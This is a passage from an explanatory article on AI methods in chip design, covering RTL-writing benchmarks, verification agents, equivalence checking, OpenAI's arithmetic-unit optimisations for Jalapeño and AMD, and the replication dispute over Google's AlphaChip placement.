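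Wong (2026) found something similar in *IC-Atlas*, which tested six agents on 33 tasks. Only 25% of the agents' final digital designs met all the requirements. The agents often failed to account for how one design stage affects another, or lost a working version while trying to improve it.

### Why demonstrations and low scores can both be right

A demonstration needs only one success on a task its makers chose, while a benchmark averages over many tasks and attempts. If an agent had a 25% chance of success on every attempt, and the attempts were independent, ten attempts would produce at least one good design with probability

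1 − 0.75^10 = 94%

Real attempts are not independent, because some tasks are much harder than others. On ChipBench, Claude 4.5 Opus solved 31% of the problems on the first try and 41% within ten tries. If every problem had been equally hard, it would have solved about 97% within ten. Repeated attempts help but leave many problems unsolved, and someone still needs a test to pick out the good design.

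Time and tools explain more of the gap. Yu and colleagues found that no model they tried could write a complete design made of several modules in one go, so they asked only for the top module. Verkor's agent built VerCore in December 2025, when the models in ChipBench were still recent. But it had 12 hours to run tools and fix mistakes, and it used Spike to help find the first wrong register write. Similarly detailed feedback doubled the success rate on AIChipBench. Agents on AIChipBench also had strict limits, and in about a quarter of their attempts to build circuits, they ran out of time or other resources before submitting anything.

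The results also depend on how strict the checks are. A company usually reports that its design passed the company's own tests, while a benchmark adds tests that the agent has never seen. Many designs on AIChipBench looked finished but failed when Wang and colleagues ran new tests, though VerCore and VerTQ might pass such tests. Together, the demonstrations and benchmarks show that agents can produce a complete design but can't yet do so reliably.

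### Agents that write the tests

If how much a company can trust an AI-written circuit depends on the tests, better tests could be more valuable than writing RTL faster. They would also help with circuits written by people, where verification already takes much of a project's effort. A verification agent reads the specification, lists the behaviour to check, writes test benches and formal properties, runs them, and looks for cases that these checks missed. When a test fails, the agent works out whether the circuit or the test is wrong.

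Writing checks for a circuit is hard for AI models. Youngman and colleagues cite pass rates of about 3% to 34% on tasks such as writing test benches and formal properties, although newer models would probably do better. An agent can also misread the specification in the same way as the circuit's author. If a specification says that a counter "counts to ten", a model might include 10 in both the circuit and the test, and the test would pass even if the specification meant the counter to stop at 9. An independent reference such as Spike helps because it doesn't depend on the model's reading of the specification.

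The main suppliers of EDA tools are adding AI agents. Synopsys is building verification agents with Nvidia's software and Nemotron models, according to 快科技's *英伟达推出自主AI工程师* (2026). Nvidia's wider set of tools also works with software from Synopsys's rivals Cadence and Siemens.

The large speed-ups announced with these tools are vendors' claims, and none of them is for verification agents. The fiftyfold figure is for quantum chemistry calculations at Samsung and TSMC, which manufacture chips. Cadence's twentyfold figure is for simulating several physical effects together, such as heat and electricity, and the tenfold figure is for Siemens' Solido software. Faster simulation could shorten one step of a chip project, but it doesn't show that an agent can find bugs 10 or 50 times as fast as an engineer.

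A fair test of that claim would give teams of engineers similar circuits and randomly choose which teams use the agent. It would measure the hours each team needs to reach the same coverage, including time spent checking the agent's work and dismissing false alarms. It would also count the bugs each team misses, for example by planting known bugs in the circuits beforehand. Wang and colleagues planted 48 bugs to check their own benchmark, and the tests that agents could see caught only 3 of them, while the full set caught 43. A team using the weaker tests would have finished sooner and looked more productive.

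Planted bugs may be easier or harder to find than real ones, so the strongest evidence would come from manufactured chips. A vendor could publish how many bugs customers found after tape-out and how many designs needed new masks for comparable projects with and without its agent.

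## Improving circuits that engineers have already optimised

An AI agent that improves an existing circuit can compare each new version with the old one, which already works, so it relies much less on tests written from a specification than an agent designing a new circuit does. But engineers may have spent years on the old circuit and already found most of the obvious improvements.

A model reads the RTL of one block, such as a multiplier, and rewrites part of it. An equivalence checker tries to prove that the new block behaves like the old one. If the proof succeeds, a synthesis tool estimates the new block's power, performance and area (PPA). The model then uses the results to choose its next change.

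### Proving that two circuits match

Suppose a block computes a × b + a × c, where all three inputs are 8-bit whole numbers. Built as written, it needs two multipliers and an adder. The expression equals a × (b + c), which needs only one multiplier and an adder. A simple multiplier forms a one-bit product for every pair of input bits, so the first version forms 2 × 8 × 8 = 128 of them. The sum b + c can be 9 bits long, so the second version forms 8 × 9 = 72.

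A model could easily miss that last detail. If it kept only 8 bits of b + c, then 200 + 100 would give 44 instead of 300, because an 8-bit number starts again from zero after 255. A test with only small numbers would not expose the mistake.

Equivalence checking means proving that two circuits give the same outputs for every possible input. The checker connects both circuits to the same inputs and searches for values that make their outputs differ. Trying every input is usually impossible, since two 64-bit numbers have 2^128 combinations, so the checker analyses the logic instead. It proves that no inputs make the outputs differ for the correct version above, and for the faulty one it returns a counterexample, such as a = 1, b = 200 and c = 100, which the model can use to fix the error.

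The proof is simplest when both versions have the same registers, because the tool can compare the logic between registers piece by piece. If the model has moved or removed registers, engineers need sequential equivalence checking. 雷峰网's *OpenAI 联手 AMD，在旗舰 GPU 中抠出 14% 物理极限* explains that this requires the tool to match the states of the two circuits, starting from a reset, and show that they behave alike after any legal sequence of inputs.

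Pauses in the flow of data often cause trouble. A register between two steps may also hold a result while the next block is busy. If a model removes that register, the circuit can work correctly as long as data keeps flowing, then overwrite a result the first time the next block pauses. Some redesigns also change the timing on purpose. A multiplier that produces its result after one clock tick instead of two can't directly replace the original if the circuits around it are built to read the result on the second tick, so engineers have to adjust either those circuits or the multiplier's interface.

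Sometimes the proof never finishes because the circuit has too many possible states. The new version may still be correct, but the engineers have to check it some other way or drop it.

### PrefixRL

Nvidia researchers ran a search of this kind before language models could write useful RTL. *PrefixRL* (Roy, Raiman and colleagues, 2022) used reinforcement learning, in which a program learns from rewards for its actions, to train a neural network to design adders.

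When people add two long numbers by hand, each column may have to wait for a carry from the column to its right. A simple adder has the same problem. Let x₀ to x₃ describe four columns, each recording whether its column creates a carry or passes one on, and let ∘ be the operation that combines neighbouring descriptions. The simple adder computes

y₁ = x₁ ∘ x₀, then y₂ = x₂ ∘ y₁, then y₃ = x₃ ∘ y₂

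which takes three operations, one after another. A faster adder computes z = x₃ ∘ x₂ at the same time as y₁, and then y₂ and y₃ = z ∘ y₁ together. It gets the same answers in two steps, but needs four operations and so more gates. The answers match because grouping doesn't matter for ∘, just as (1 + 2) + 3 equals 1 + (2 + 3).

For 64-bit numbers, the simple design uses 63 operations in 63 steps, while a well-known fast one uses 192 operations in 6 steps. Many designs fall between these extremes. Even for 32 bits, there are up to about 2^465 possible arrangements.

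PrefixRL starts from one of the two extremes and adds or removes one operation at each step. A fixed procedure then repairs the design, so the search can't produce an adder that gives wrong answers. A synthesis tool measures the circuit's area and delay, and the network is rewarded for reducing them. Roy and colleagues trained 15 versions, each with a different weighting of area against delay.

Synthesising every candidate was slow but necessary. The number of operations is a poor guide to area, and the number of steps is a poor guide to speed, because a gate that feeds many others needs extra strength and wires take up room. Designs that Roy and colleagues found with a simple formula got much worse when synthesised. Synthesising a 64-bit adder took up to 36 seconds on average, and training took at least 100,000 steps. Synthesising one design at a time would have taken about 42 days, so the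 researchers ran 192 synthesis processes in parallel.

At the same delay, PrefixRL's best 32-bit adders used up to 16.0% less area than earlier designs, and its best 64-bit adders used up to 30.2% less. Roy and colleagues left out power because simulating it would have taken too much computation. They also assumed that all input bits arrive at the same time, which may not be true inside a larger circuit.

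PrefixRL works only on circuits with this structure. A language model can read and rewrite almost any block, but it can also break one, so its changes require the equivalence check that PrefixRL didn't need. According to *How Nvidia Uses AI to Design Chips*, Nvidia's chief scientist, Bill Dally, hopes to go much further and ask a model for a new GPU, then leave it to work unattended for a couple of days.

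### Jalapeño's arithmetic units

OpenAI's *Advancing chip design with OpenAI models* (18 November 2026) covers the company's Jalapeño chip, circuits from AMD and two small open-source processors. The Jalapeño work began in early 2025 with models that are now far out of date. 凤凰网科技's *AI开始优化芯片“大脑”* (2026) says the first model was GPT-4o, while 雷峰网 says it was o3-mini.

The models worked on two parts of the chip. The matrix unit multiplies matrices, and the vector unit handles other calculations on lists of numbers, such as additions, conversions between number formats and special functions. The models tried different logic for the same calculation, moved work from one clock cycle to another, let several operations share hardware, and reduced the data that the circuits stored between steps.

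雷峰网 illustrates this with a circuit that multiplies 16 pairs of 8-bit numbers and adds up the products. Adding the products one at a time takes 15 additions in a row. Adding them in pairs, then adding those sums in pairs, and so on, still takes 15 additions but needs only four layers.

The position of the registers also matters. The first layer produces eight 17-bit sums, so registers placed after it must hold 136 bits. The second produces four 18-bit sums, so registers placed there hold only 72. Moving the registers from the first position to the second saves 64 bits of storage, but another layer of addition must then finish within the first clock tick. A synthesis tool can simplify the logic on either side of the registers, much as one independently found AlphaEvolve's saving on a TPU circuit, but it is less free to reorganise the calculation across them. This may be why the models could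 still find savings in circuits that had already gone through good tools.

Floating-point arithmetic, which the vector unit uses, allows less freedom to rearrange calculations because each step rounds its result. With ordinary 32-bit floating-point numbers, (100,000,000 + 1) − 100,000,000 gives 0, while (100,000,000 − 100,000,000) + 1 gives 1. A rewrite that changes the order of additions can therefore fail an equivalence check even though both versions are reasonable.

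One redesigned multiplier had about 15% less cell area (the total area of its logic gates and registers) and finished in one clock cycle instead of two. An adder also shrank by about 15% but still took two cycles. OpenAI estimates that its models' changes cut cell area by about 13% across the whole vector unit and 10% across the whole matrix unit, according to 凤凰网科技.

Engineers confirmed that the new circuits work in silicon when they tested the first chips, which is stronger evidence than most AI-designed circuits have. The estimate of the saving still comes from comparing designs, because OpenAI didn't manufacture a second Jalapeño with the old circuits. OpenAI says the optimised arithmetic let its team fit more computing power into the chip on schedule.

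### AMD's GPU and CPU circuits

AMD's circuits are a harder test because its engineers had refined them for years. OpenAI's models rewrote the SystemVerilog for important blocks of a flagship AMD GPU and used Synopsys tools to check the blocks' behaviour and estimate their power, performance and area (PPA). The best improvement was 14%. AMD has put some of the changes into a chip design that it recently sent for manufacture, and others into production files for later versions. It also validated single-digit percentage gains on important blocks of its next flagship CPU.

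AMD's decision to use the changes is good evidence that they are correct and worthwhile, since a mistake in a manufactured GPU would be very expensive. But it doesn't show how large the typical gain was. Fourteen percent is the maximum, so most of the blocks probably improved by less.

The percentage itself is also hard to interpret. PPA combines three quantities, and OpenAI has not disclosed how it combined them or how much each one changed. One possible formula is

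score = speed ÷ (power × area)

If speed rises by 3% while power and area each fall by 5%, the score rises by 14%, since 1.03 ÷ (0.95 × 0.95) = 1.14. A 12% cut in area alone also raises it by 14%. The first result would help a GPU that is limited by heat, while the second would mainly make the chip cheaper or leave room for other circuits.

AMD hasn't confirmed which products will use the changes. 快科技's *AI造芯真能成！一年的活5个月干完* (2026) mentions speculation about AMD's coming RDNA5, CDNA5 and Zen 6 designs, but no official statement links them to this work. OpenAI hasn't released the old and new gate lists, or said which equivalence checks it used or how many versions its models tried. No one has published measurements from finished AMD chips containing the new circuits.

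Neither AMD nor OpenAI is an independent judge of the 14%, since both benefit if AMD does well. OpenAI plans to use 6 gigawatts of AMD GPUs, according to AMD, and has an option on about 10% of the company. MediaPost's *OpenAI Strikes Chip Deal With AMD, Options A 10% Stake* reports that part of that option depends on AMD's share price reaching $600. These interests don't make the results false, and a large customer also has good reasons to want better chips.

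### A year of progress in under five months

OpenAI also says the collaboration made about a year of engineering progress in less than five months. Ferreira (2026), in *OpenAI helped AMD improve its upcoming flagship GPU design by 14% PPA*, summarises this as a year of chip development, a wording that could suggest the GPU will come out seven months early.

The claim is that the designs of these blocks improved in five months by about as much as AMD's engineers normally improve them in a year, or at least 2.4 times as fast. The rest of the GPU still had to go through verification, layout and manufacture, so AMD could have received a better chip on the same date it had planned.

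Even the 2.4 figure is uncertain because it depends on how much the engineers would have achieved without AI. OpenAI hasn't described a second team working on the same blocks without AI, so the one-year figure is presumably an estimate based on past progress. It also matters how much computing the models used and how many engineers took part, since five months of work by a larger team would be less impressive.

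The rate of improvement may not last, either. A new method can quickly find savings that older methods missed, but further gains then get harder. The Chinese technology news site 雷峰网 says that in a mature flagship design, even a 1% to 2% improvement in power, performance and area (PPA) can take enormous effort. But the models are still improving, so later ones may find savings that current ones can't.

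### From a smaller block to a better chip

A block takes up only part of a chip, so shrinking it by 10% shrinks the chip by less. OpenAI hasn't published the areas of Jalapeño's parts, but a hypothetical accelerator shows the arithmetic:

| Part | Share of chip area | Reduction | Saving for the chip |
|---|---|---|---|
| Matrix units | 25% | 10% | 2.5% |
| Vector units | 10% | 13% | 1.3% |
| Memory, connections and the rest | 65% | 0% | 0% |
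| Whole chip | 100% | | 3.8% |

The real saving could be smaller because cell area doesn't include all the space a unit needs for wiring. Layout can also undo part of a saving. Suppose a model replaces two adders that never run at the same time with one shared adder. The synthesis tool reports fewer gates, but data from distant parts of the chip now has to reach the same place. This requires longer wires, extra circuits to strengthen the signals and a selector for the adder's inputs, and the added delay may require a slower clock.

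If a circuit's multiplier is its slowest part but rounding is almost as slow, even a much faster multiplier lets the clock speed up only slightly.

A company can also use the saved area to add more arithmetic units. Ten percent smaller matrix units leave room for about 11% more of them. This helps most when a model reads a prompt, a phase that OpenAI describes as limited by computing. Generating the reply depends more on how fast the chip can fetch data from memory, so extra matrix units help it much less. If a request spends half its time on each phase, and the new units help only the first, the whole request takes

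0.5 ÷ 1.11 + 0.5 = 0.95

times as long as before, a saving of 5%. Smaller units may also use less power, which would be valuable in a data centre even if the chip ran no faster.

### Two small processors

OpenAI also compared its models on PicoRV32 and Ibex, two open-source 32-bit RISC-V processors. In one task, a model received the existing RTL and tried to make the processor complete more instructions per second. In the other, it had to write a processor from scratch, given only a written specification and an interface template.

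A design scored zero if it failed the functional tests or took up more than 16 times the area of the original. Otherwise, its score depended on two quantities:

instructions per second = instructions per clock tick × clock ticks per second

The test measured instructions per tick on programs the model had not seen, and estimated the clock speed with Yosys, an open-source synthesis tool. A model has to balance the two. A new design that completes twice as many instructions per tick but needs a 20% slower clock is 2 × 0.8 = 1.6 times as fast.

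OpenAI scored 9,881 runs across different models, tasks and budgets. GPT-6.2 Astra, using about 112,000 tokens per run, had the highest average score for improving both processors. On PicoRV32 it scored about twice as high as GPT-6 Astra. The budgets were similar, so it probably scored higher because it made better changes, not because it could try more of them.

All five models did better when they started from a specification than from an existing processor. GPT-6.2 Astra averaged over 0.7 on PicoRV32 and about 0.75 on Ibex, on OpenAI's normalised scale. In AIChipBench, by contrast, agents succeeded more often when they had a working circuit to adapt. But AIChipBench requires an exact match with a reference for an unusual circuit, while OpenAI's test scores speed in a kind of processor that many textbooks describe. Starting from a specification also leaves a model freer to reorganise the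 design.

Starting from scratch also made the task easier in ways that wouldn't be acceptable in a product. A model could leave out the original processor's performance counters and some extra instructions. The limit of 16 times the original area was also generous, particularly for PicoRV32, whose designer prioritised small size over speed. OpenAI acknowledges that future tests need stricter requirements for features and area, and timing checks after physical synthesis.

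This makes the RISC-V results a useful comparison between models, but weaker evidence than AMD's that AI can improve a well-tuned circuit.

### ArchAgent

Many useful changes alter what a circuit does, so an equivalence checker would reject them. Berkeley's ArchAgent searches for changes that affect a processor's speed but not the results of its programs.

It began with cache replacement, the policy that determines what to remove when a processor's cache is full. Suppose a cache has room for two items and a program repeatedly reads A, B and C in that order. A common policy removes the least recently used item, which here is always the one the program needs next, so the cache never helps. With a policy that always keeps A, the program would find the item it needs in the cache a third of the time. With either policy, the program gets the correct data, since the processor can fetch a missing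 item from the larger memory.

According to *ArchAgent v2* (2026), the first version used AlphaEvolve to write policies in C++ and ran them in ChampSim, a processor simulator, on recordings of many programs. The policies could use 48 kilobytes to keep track of the cache's contents. Each policy's score was the number of instructions completed per clock tick.

In two days, the system found a policy that beat the previous best by 5.3% on recordings of Google's workloads on multi-core processors. On SPEC 2006, a standard set of test programs, it took 18 days to gain 0.9%. Researchers had already tuned policies heavily for SPEC, so there was probably less room for improvement. *ArchAgent* (2026) estimates that the search was 3 to 5 times as fast as human researchers, based on the effort that went into the earlier policies.

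A company could also retune a policy after manufacture for the programs a particular machine runs, if the chip allowed it. On SPEC, this raised the gain over the best earlier policy to 2.4%. However, the retuned policy may do worse when the programs change.

These results come from a simulator, and *ArchAgent* calls for faster and more accurate simulators. The 48-kilobyte limit keeps the policies' storage realistic, but engineers would still have to write the RTL and check that the circuit can make each decision in time. The second version of the system works on prefetching, guessing what data a program will need and loading it early.

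### GPT-Synopsys

OpenAI's models already use Synopsys tools to check and measure their changes to circuits. In October, Uko (2026) reported in *OpenAI and Synopsys partner to build "GPT-Synopsys" for autonomous chip design* that the two companies are developing GPT-Synopsys, a model trained specifically for this work. The model is meant to run EDA tools itself, read their reports on timing, area and failed checks, and use those reports to write the next version of a circuit.

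Much of the model's value would depend on avoiding useless tool runs. If one candidate in 50 is an improvement and each takes an hour to check, a search needs an average of 50 hours of tool time for every improvement it finds. If the model learned from earlier reports to discard half of the bad candidates before they were checked, that would fall to about 25 hours.

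## Laying out chips and radio circuits by search

Synthesis produces a netlist, a list of gates and their connections that doesn't specify where anything goes on the chip. Software has searched for good positions since the 1960s, so a new AI method has to beat strong older programs as well as human engineers. Researchers still disagree about whether Google's AlphaChip, the best-known AI system for this job, does that.

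### Placement as an optimisation problem

Engineers divide a large chip into dozens of blocks and lay out each one separately. A block can contain a few hundred macros, which are large ready-made parts such as memories, and millions of standard cells, the small logic gates. The macros usually go in first because the cells have to fit around them.

The exact length of a wire depends on its route, which comes later, so placement programs use an estimate. For each connection, they take the smallest rectangle that contains all its end points and add the width to the height:

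length ≈ (largest x − smallest x) + (largest y − smallest y)

If a connection joins points at (1, 1), (4, 2) and (2, 5), the estimate is 3 + 4 = 7. Shorter wires generally use less power and carry signals sooner. But a program that only shortened wires would crowd the components together and leave no room to route them. The cost formula therefore includes congestion, which measures how much of the available wiring space the connections need, and density, which measures how full each area is:

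cost = wire length + λ × congestion + γ × density

The weights λ and γ can determine whether a move counts as an improvement. Suppose moving a memory lowers the wire-length score from 0.070 to 0.060 but raises congestion from 0.90 to 1.00. The total cost falls by 0.009 if λ is 0.01, but rises by 0.04 if λ is 0.5. Researchers have used both values of λ when testing AlphaChip.

Simulated annealing, a method from the 1980s, starts with any layout and repeatedly moves or swaps components. It keeps every change that lowers the cost. It also accepts some that raise it, because a layout may have to get worse before it can get better. A common rule accepts a cost increase of Δ with probability

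e^(−Δ/T)

where T is a "temperature" that the program gradually lowers. An increase of 0.01 has a 37% chance of acceptance when T is 0.01, but less than 1% when T is 0.002. Newer "analytical" programs such as RePlAce move all the components at once. RePlAce treats them as electric charges that repel each other, which spreads them out while the program keeps connected parts close.

### How AlphaChip places a block

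AlphaChip treats placement as a game in which each move puts one macro on the chip. *Chip Placement with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2020) gave the first full description, and a revised version appeared in *Nature* as *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (2021). Placing 1,000 groups of components on a grid of 1,000 squares allows more than 10^2,500 arrangements, compared with about 10^360 positions in Go.

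The method works as follows:

1. Group the millions of standard cells into a few thousand clusters and divide the block into a grid, typically with about 30 rows and 30 columns.
2. Sort the macros by size, largest first, so that a big one doesn't arrive when only small gaps remain.
3. Give a neural network the current state: the netlist, the positions chosen so far, the size of the next macro and some facts about the manufacturing process.
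4. Rule out squares where the macro would overlap another or make an area too full. The network gives each remaining square a probability, and the macro goes on one of them. This is the action.
5. After the last macro, place the clusters of cells with a program that treats connections as springs.
6. Calculate the cost. The reward is the cost with a minus sign, and every earlier move earns zero.
7. Adjust the network to make moves that led to high rewards more likely, then start again with an empty block.

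A commercial tool then places the individual cells and measures timing, power and area. AlphaChip can't use those measurements as its reward, because the tool may take up to 72 hours to evaluate one layout and training requires hundreds of thousands of examples. It uses the cost formula instead, which is fast to compute but doesn't calculate timing.

The network can also learn from other blocks before placing a new one. This pre-training is AlphaChip's main difference from simulated annealing, which starts from scratch each time. Mirhoseini and colleagues first trained part of the network to predict the reward of 10,000 finished layouts. They then trained the whole system on 20 blocks from Google's TPU accelerators for 48 hours. A pre-trained network can place a new block in under a second, and further training on that block, called fine-tuning, improves the result.

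### The six-hour claim

The *Nature* paper reports that AlphaChip produced layouts in under six hours that were "superior or comparable" to human ones in all key metrics. The evidence came from five TPU blocks. On all five, the slowest signal path in AlphaChip's layout missed its timing target by less than the slowest path in the human layout. On one block, AlphaChip also cut the area by 16%.

The other results were closer. AlphaChip's layouts used less power than the human layouts on three of the five blocks and had shorter wires on three. Their total delay across all paths that were too slow was better on only two. "Comparable" therefore includes some cases where AlphaChip did worse, and five blocks are too few to say how often that would happen.

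The size of the speed-up is also uncertain. The 2020 preprint said engineers needed several weeks per block, while the *Nature* paper said they needed months. A Google talk summarised in CHIPS Alliance's *How Google is Applying Machine Learning to Macro Placement* gave 24 hours for the TPU v4, compared with six to eight weeks for an engineer. AlphaChip's layout had 3% shorter wires but 23 more violations of the factory's design rules. Even with some time added to fix the violations, the task would still be much faster.

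### The first replication and Markov's critique

Google published code for the method in January 2022. Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) at the University of California, San Diego, tried to reproduce the results and found that simulated annealing, human experts and a commercial program generally did better than Google's method. They used public designs because Google had not released its TPU blocks. They also had to reconstruct two parts of the method that Google supplied only as compiled programs, and they did no pre-training.

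Igor Markov, a placement researcher, combined these results with an unpublished study from inside Google that had also favoured simulated annealing. Markov (2023), in *The False Dawn*, concluded that AlphaChip trailed human designers, simulated annealing and commercial software. A later version appeared in a computing journal in November 2024 as *Reevaluating Google’s Reinforcement Learning for IC Macro Placement*. Its main objections are:

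- The six hours leave out the 48 hours of pre-training. They also cover only the macros, while rival programs place the cells too.
- Google gave no details of the human designers' experience or effort, so nobody can tell how strong the human layouts were.
- RePlAce was built to place millions of separate cells, but Google ran it on clusters, which may have made it look worse.
- The reward ignores timing, so the reported timing gains could be chance or the work of the commercial tool that finished the layout.
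- Nobody outside Google can check results on private blocks.

Google could have avoided the last problem by adding public test circuits. Madden, another placement researcher, told Communications of the ACM that "everybody has a secret sauce", which is why the field has public benchmarks on which companies can test their private methods. But public circuits mostly use older manufacturing processes, so a method tuned for a modern TPU may do worse on them for reasons that wouldn't matter to Google.

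Markov's article also repeats fraud allegations from a former Google employee's lawsuit. Google's researchers deny them and cite a company investigator's sworn statement that the employee had said he had no evidence of fraud.

### Nature's addendum and Google's reply

*Nature* added a warning to the paper in September 2023 and began a second review. A year later, it removed the warning and published an addendum by the Google team. Google DeepMind's *How AlphaChip transformed computer chip design* announced the addendum, the name AlphaChip and the release of a pre-trained network. Markov replied that the addendum's one new result was for another private block. He added that without a list of the circuits used in pre-training, outsiders could not rule out that the network had been pre-trained on a test circuit.

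*That Chip Has Sailed* (Goldie, Mirhoseini and Dean, 2024), the Google team's November reply to its critics, argues that the San Diego researchers had not tested the published method. They skipped pre-training, which removed the method's main advantage. On Ariane, an open-source processor, a network without pre-training needed 48 hours to approach what a pre-trained one achieved in six. The researchers also used 26 processes to generate training examples instead of 512, and 8 GPUs instead of 16. They stopped some training runs early and tested circuits designed for 45- and 12-nanometre manufacturing, while Google's were below 7 nanometres.

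Goldie and colleagues also describe a blind test from May 2020. Engineers ranked layouts of 20 TPU blocks without knowing where each had come from, and a panel of seven experts reviewed the rankings. AlphaChip beat one leading commercial program on 13 blocks and lost on 4, and beat another on 15 and lost on 1. The rest were ties. Its layouts also came first more often than those by human experts. This is better evidence than the five blocks in *Nature*, but outsiders can't repeat the test, and Google can't name the commercial programs because their licences forbid public comparisons.

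The strongest practical argument for AlphaChip is that Google manufactures chips with its layouts. Google used 10 of them in the TPU v5e, 15 in the v5p and 25 in Trillium, the next generation, as well as 7 in its Axion processors. A company would be unlikely to put poor layouts in such expensive chips to defend a paper. This shows that the layouts are good enough for production and that Google's engineers preferred them to their alternatives, but not how a well-tuned simulated annealing program would have done on the same blocks.

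Both sides have interests in the outcome. Markov worked for Synopsys, which sells competing software. He was also a co-author of the unpublished Google study, which his article didn't disclose. Kahng, a senior author of the replication, had helped write RePlAce. Goldie and colleagues were defending their own invention.

### The second replication

Cheng and colleagues then repeated their work to address most of Google's objections. The study, *An Updated Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, passed peer review in December 2025. It starts from Google's pre-trained network, uses 256 processes to generate examples, trains for twice as long as recommended, and adds circuits for 7-nanometre manufacturing.

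The researchers also improved simulated annealing by running 80 searches at once and regularly replacing the weaker layouts with copies of the best eight. In Google's 2020 comparison, annealing had produced 14% longer wires than AlphaChip. The improved version achieved a better cost-function score than the pre-trained AlphaChip on six of nine test cases and shorter final wires on seven. However, AlphaChip had the smaller total delay on six of the nine.

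The results for BlackParrot, a four-core processor in a 45-nanometre process, show why the choice of measure matters:

| Method | Cost formula | Wire length | Total delay beyond deadlines | Computing used |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AlphaChip, pre-trained | 0.970 | 33.2 m | 1,487 ns | 21,507 CPU-hours |
| Simulated annealing | 0.878 | 28.9 m | 3,013 ns | 896 CPU-hours |
| Cadence's commercial tool | 1.024 | 23.1 m | 356 ns | 2.6 CPU-hours |
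| Human experts | 1.263 | 25.9 m | 322 ns | |

Lower is better in every column. The humans had the worst score on the cost formula but the smallest delay in the finished layout, while simulated annealing had the best score and the largest delay. In a separate test of 30 AlphaChip layouts, the formula's rank correlation was 0.40 with final wire length and only 0.09 with total delay, where 1 means identical rankings. So a better search won't necessarily produce a better chip unless someone also improves the formula.

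On the disputed points, the new study found the following.

Pre-training helped on the largest circuit, made of four copies of Ariane with 532 macros in total, where training from scratch failed completely. On three versions of the ordinary Ariane, it saved little or no time. When Cheng and colleagues pre-trained their own network, it did worse than Google's, and some runs failed when they added more varied examples. Google's choice of training blocks, which are private, may therefore matter a lot.

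The new study still used 8 GPUs, but Google researchers had recommended that arrangement in 2022. On the one circuit with a published Google reference result, the study's researchers got a slightly lower cost than Google had, 0.761 compared with 0.787, which is good evidence that they were running the program properly. Simulated annealing got a lower cost than both on the same circuit, at 0.750.

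Critics had suspected that AlphaChip benefited from rough component positions that a commercial tool supplied before AlphaChip started. Goldie and colleagues removed that information and saw no loss of quality. Cheng and colleagues' first study had suggested an effect, but they now find much the same as Goldie and colleagues, so this objection looks settled in Google's favour.

The issue of private data remains unresolved. As of November 2025, Cheng and colleagues knew of no successful outside reproduction of the *Nature* results, and a full reproduction is impossible without the private TPU blocks.

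The evidence now favours the critics on public circuits, where older methods usually match or beat AlphaChip with far less computing. Google may still be right about its own chips, since it has many similar blocks to learn from and years of experience with the system. But the evidence does not support the broader claim that reinforcement learning had overtaken other ways of placing macros.

### Learning from finished layouts

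Chen, Xue and colleagues (2026) argue in *How Can Reinforcement Learning Achieve Expert-level Placement?* that the reward is to blame for the gap between AI and expert layouts. Most systems mainly try to shorten wires, while experts also weigh many things that are hard to put into a formula. Chen and colleagues start from an expert's finished layout, infer a sequence of moves that could have produced it, and train a model to reward similar moves. They report that the model can learn from a single design and still work on new ones.

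A general model that can read images may also be able to place macros. In *PDAGENT-BENCH*, Li, Chen and colleagues (2026) gave a small model pictures of the layout and written advice from experienced engineers. It proposed five layouts per circuit and revised each up to five times using the tool's measurements. It had the best timing on the four circuits where it was compared with several rival programs. For Ariane, the total delay was 4 nanoseconds, compared with 245 for the best rival. The layouts took up more area, though, and the comparison doesn't separate the model's contribution from the effects of the engineers' advice or the repeated feedback. Unlike AlphaChip, the model could respond to real timing measurements, which probably helped a great deal.

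### Searching over tool settings

An AI system can also leave placement to the ordinary layout tools and search for the best settings for them. These settings include how tightly to pack the cells, how much timing margin to leave and how much effort to put into reducing congestion. Twenty settings with three options each give about 3.5 billion combinations. Engineers traditionally rely on experience and try a few.

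Synopsys's DSO.ai, announced in 2020, and Cadence's Cerebrus, announced in 2021, automate this search. They launch many runs with different settings, compare the results for power, performance and area, and use them to choose the next runs. They can also stop a run early if it looks poor. If each run takes a day and a company can do 30 at once, the system can try 150 combinations in five days, while an engineer trying them one at a time would try five.

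This approach is less risky than AlphaChip's because the established tool still does the layout and checks the design rules. It also measures what the company wants to improve, rather than estimating it with a rough formula. But all those runs are expensive, in both computing and software licences, and the search can't find a layout that the tool is unable to produce.

Chip companies use both products widely. Synopsys reported 100 commercial tape-outs with DSO.ai by early 2023, and Cadence advertised up to 10 times the productivity and up to 20% better PPA when it launched Cerebrus. Cadence chose both of its figures, and they are maximums. The licence terms that limited Google's blind test also make independent comparisons rare. Cadence and Synopsys have relaxed some of their rules since 2022, which let Cheng and colleagues publish the scripts they used to run Cadence's tools.

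Language models can also tune the settings of chip layout software. ORFS-agent, a 2025 system, reads the results of each run of an open-source layout flow and picks new settings. It can use written knowledge about what a setting does, which a purely numerical search has to find by trial.

### Explaining layout and doing it

PDAGENT-BENCH also tests how well language models handle the rest of layout work. Li and colleagues gave 11 models questions and practical jobs from a set of 353 tasks. Another model graded the written answers, and its scores were within a few percentage points of those from three senior engineers. GPT-5.5's results on the first try were typical of the best models:

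| Task | GPT-5.5's score |
|---|---|
| Answering questions about layout | 80% |
| Finding the cause of a problem | 73% |
| Writing a script for Synopsys's layout tool | 46% |
| Writing a script for Cadence's layout tool | 42% |

Most of the faulty scripts were nearly correct. Of GPT-5.5's 52 failures with the Cadence tool, only four used the wrong command. In the others, the model typically invented a plausible option name, such as "-report_dir" where the tool expects "-outDir", or left out a step. A person could probably fix such mistakes quickly, but a script with a wrong option may not run. Public training data contains few examples of these scripts because companies keep theirs private.

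In a test of the whole process from netlist to finished layout, agents that could look things up in manuals and guidebooks still failed on most designs after the first two stages. Agents with step-by-step instructions and sample scripts from senior engineers got through all the stages on ten designs, averaging 53 exchanges with the tool. These agents used GPT-5 mini, a fairly weak model, so a stronger one might need less help.

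Reaching the end of the process did not always produce a usable layout. Most of the small designs met their timing targets with no rule violations. The three largest, with 270,000 to 1.5 million cells, still had 19 to 125 violations each, so a factory would not accept them. The test also left out the final check that the layout matches the netlist. In Build-a-Chip-Bench, a newer model also struggled to carry designs through to layout.

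### An antenna that evolved

Radio hardware suits search because its shape largely determines what it does. NASA showed this in 2006, when it launched the three small Space Technology 5 satellites with antennas designed by an evolutionary algorithm. Each candidate design was a short list of instructions for extending and bending a wire. A simulator scored the resulting antennas, and the program combined and altered the best ones to make the next generation.

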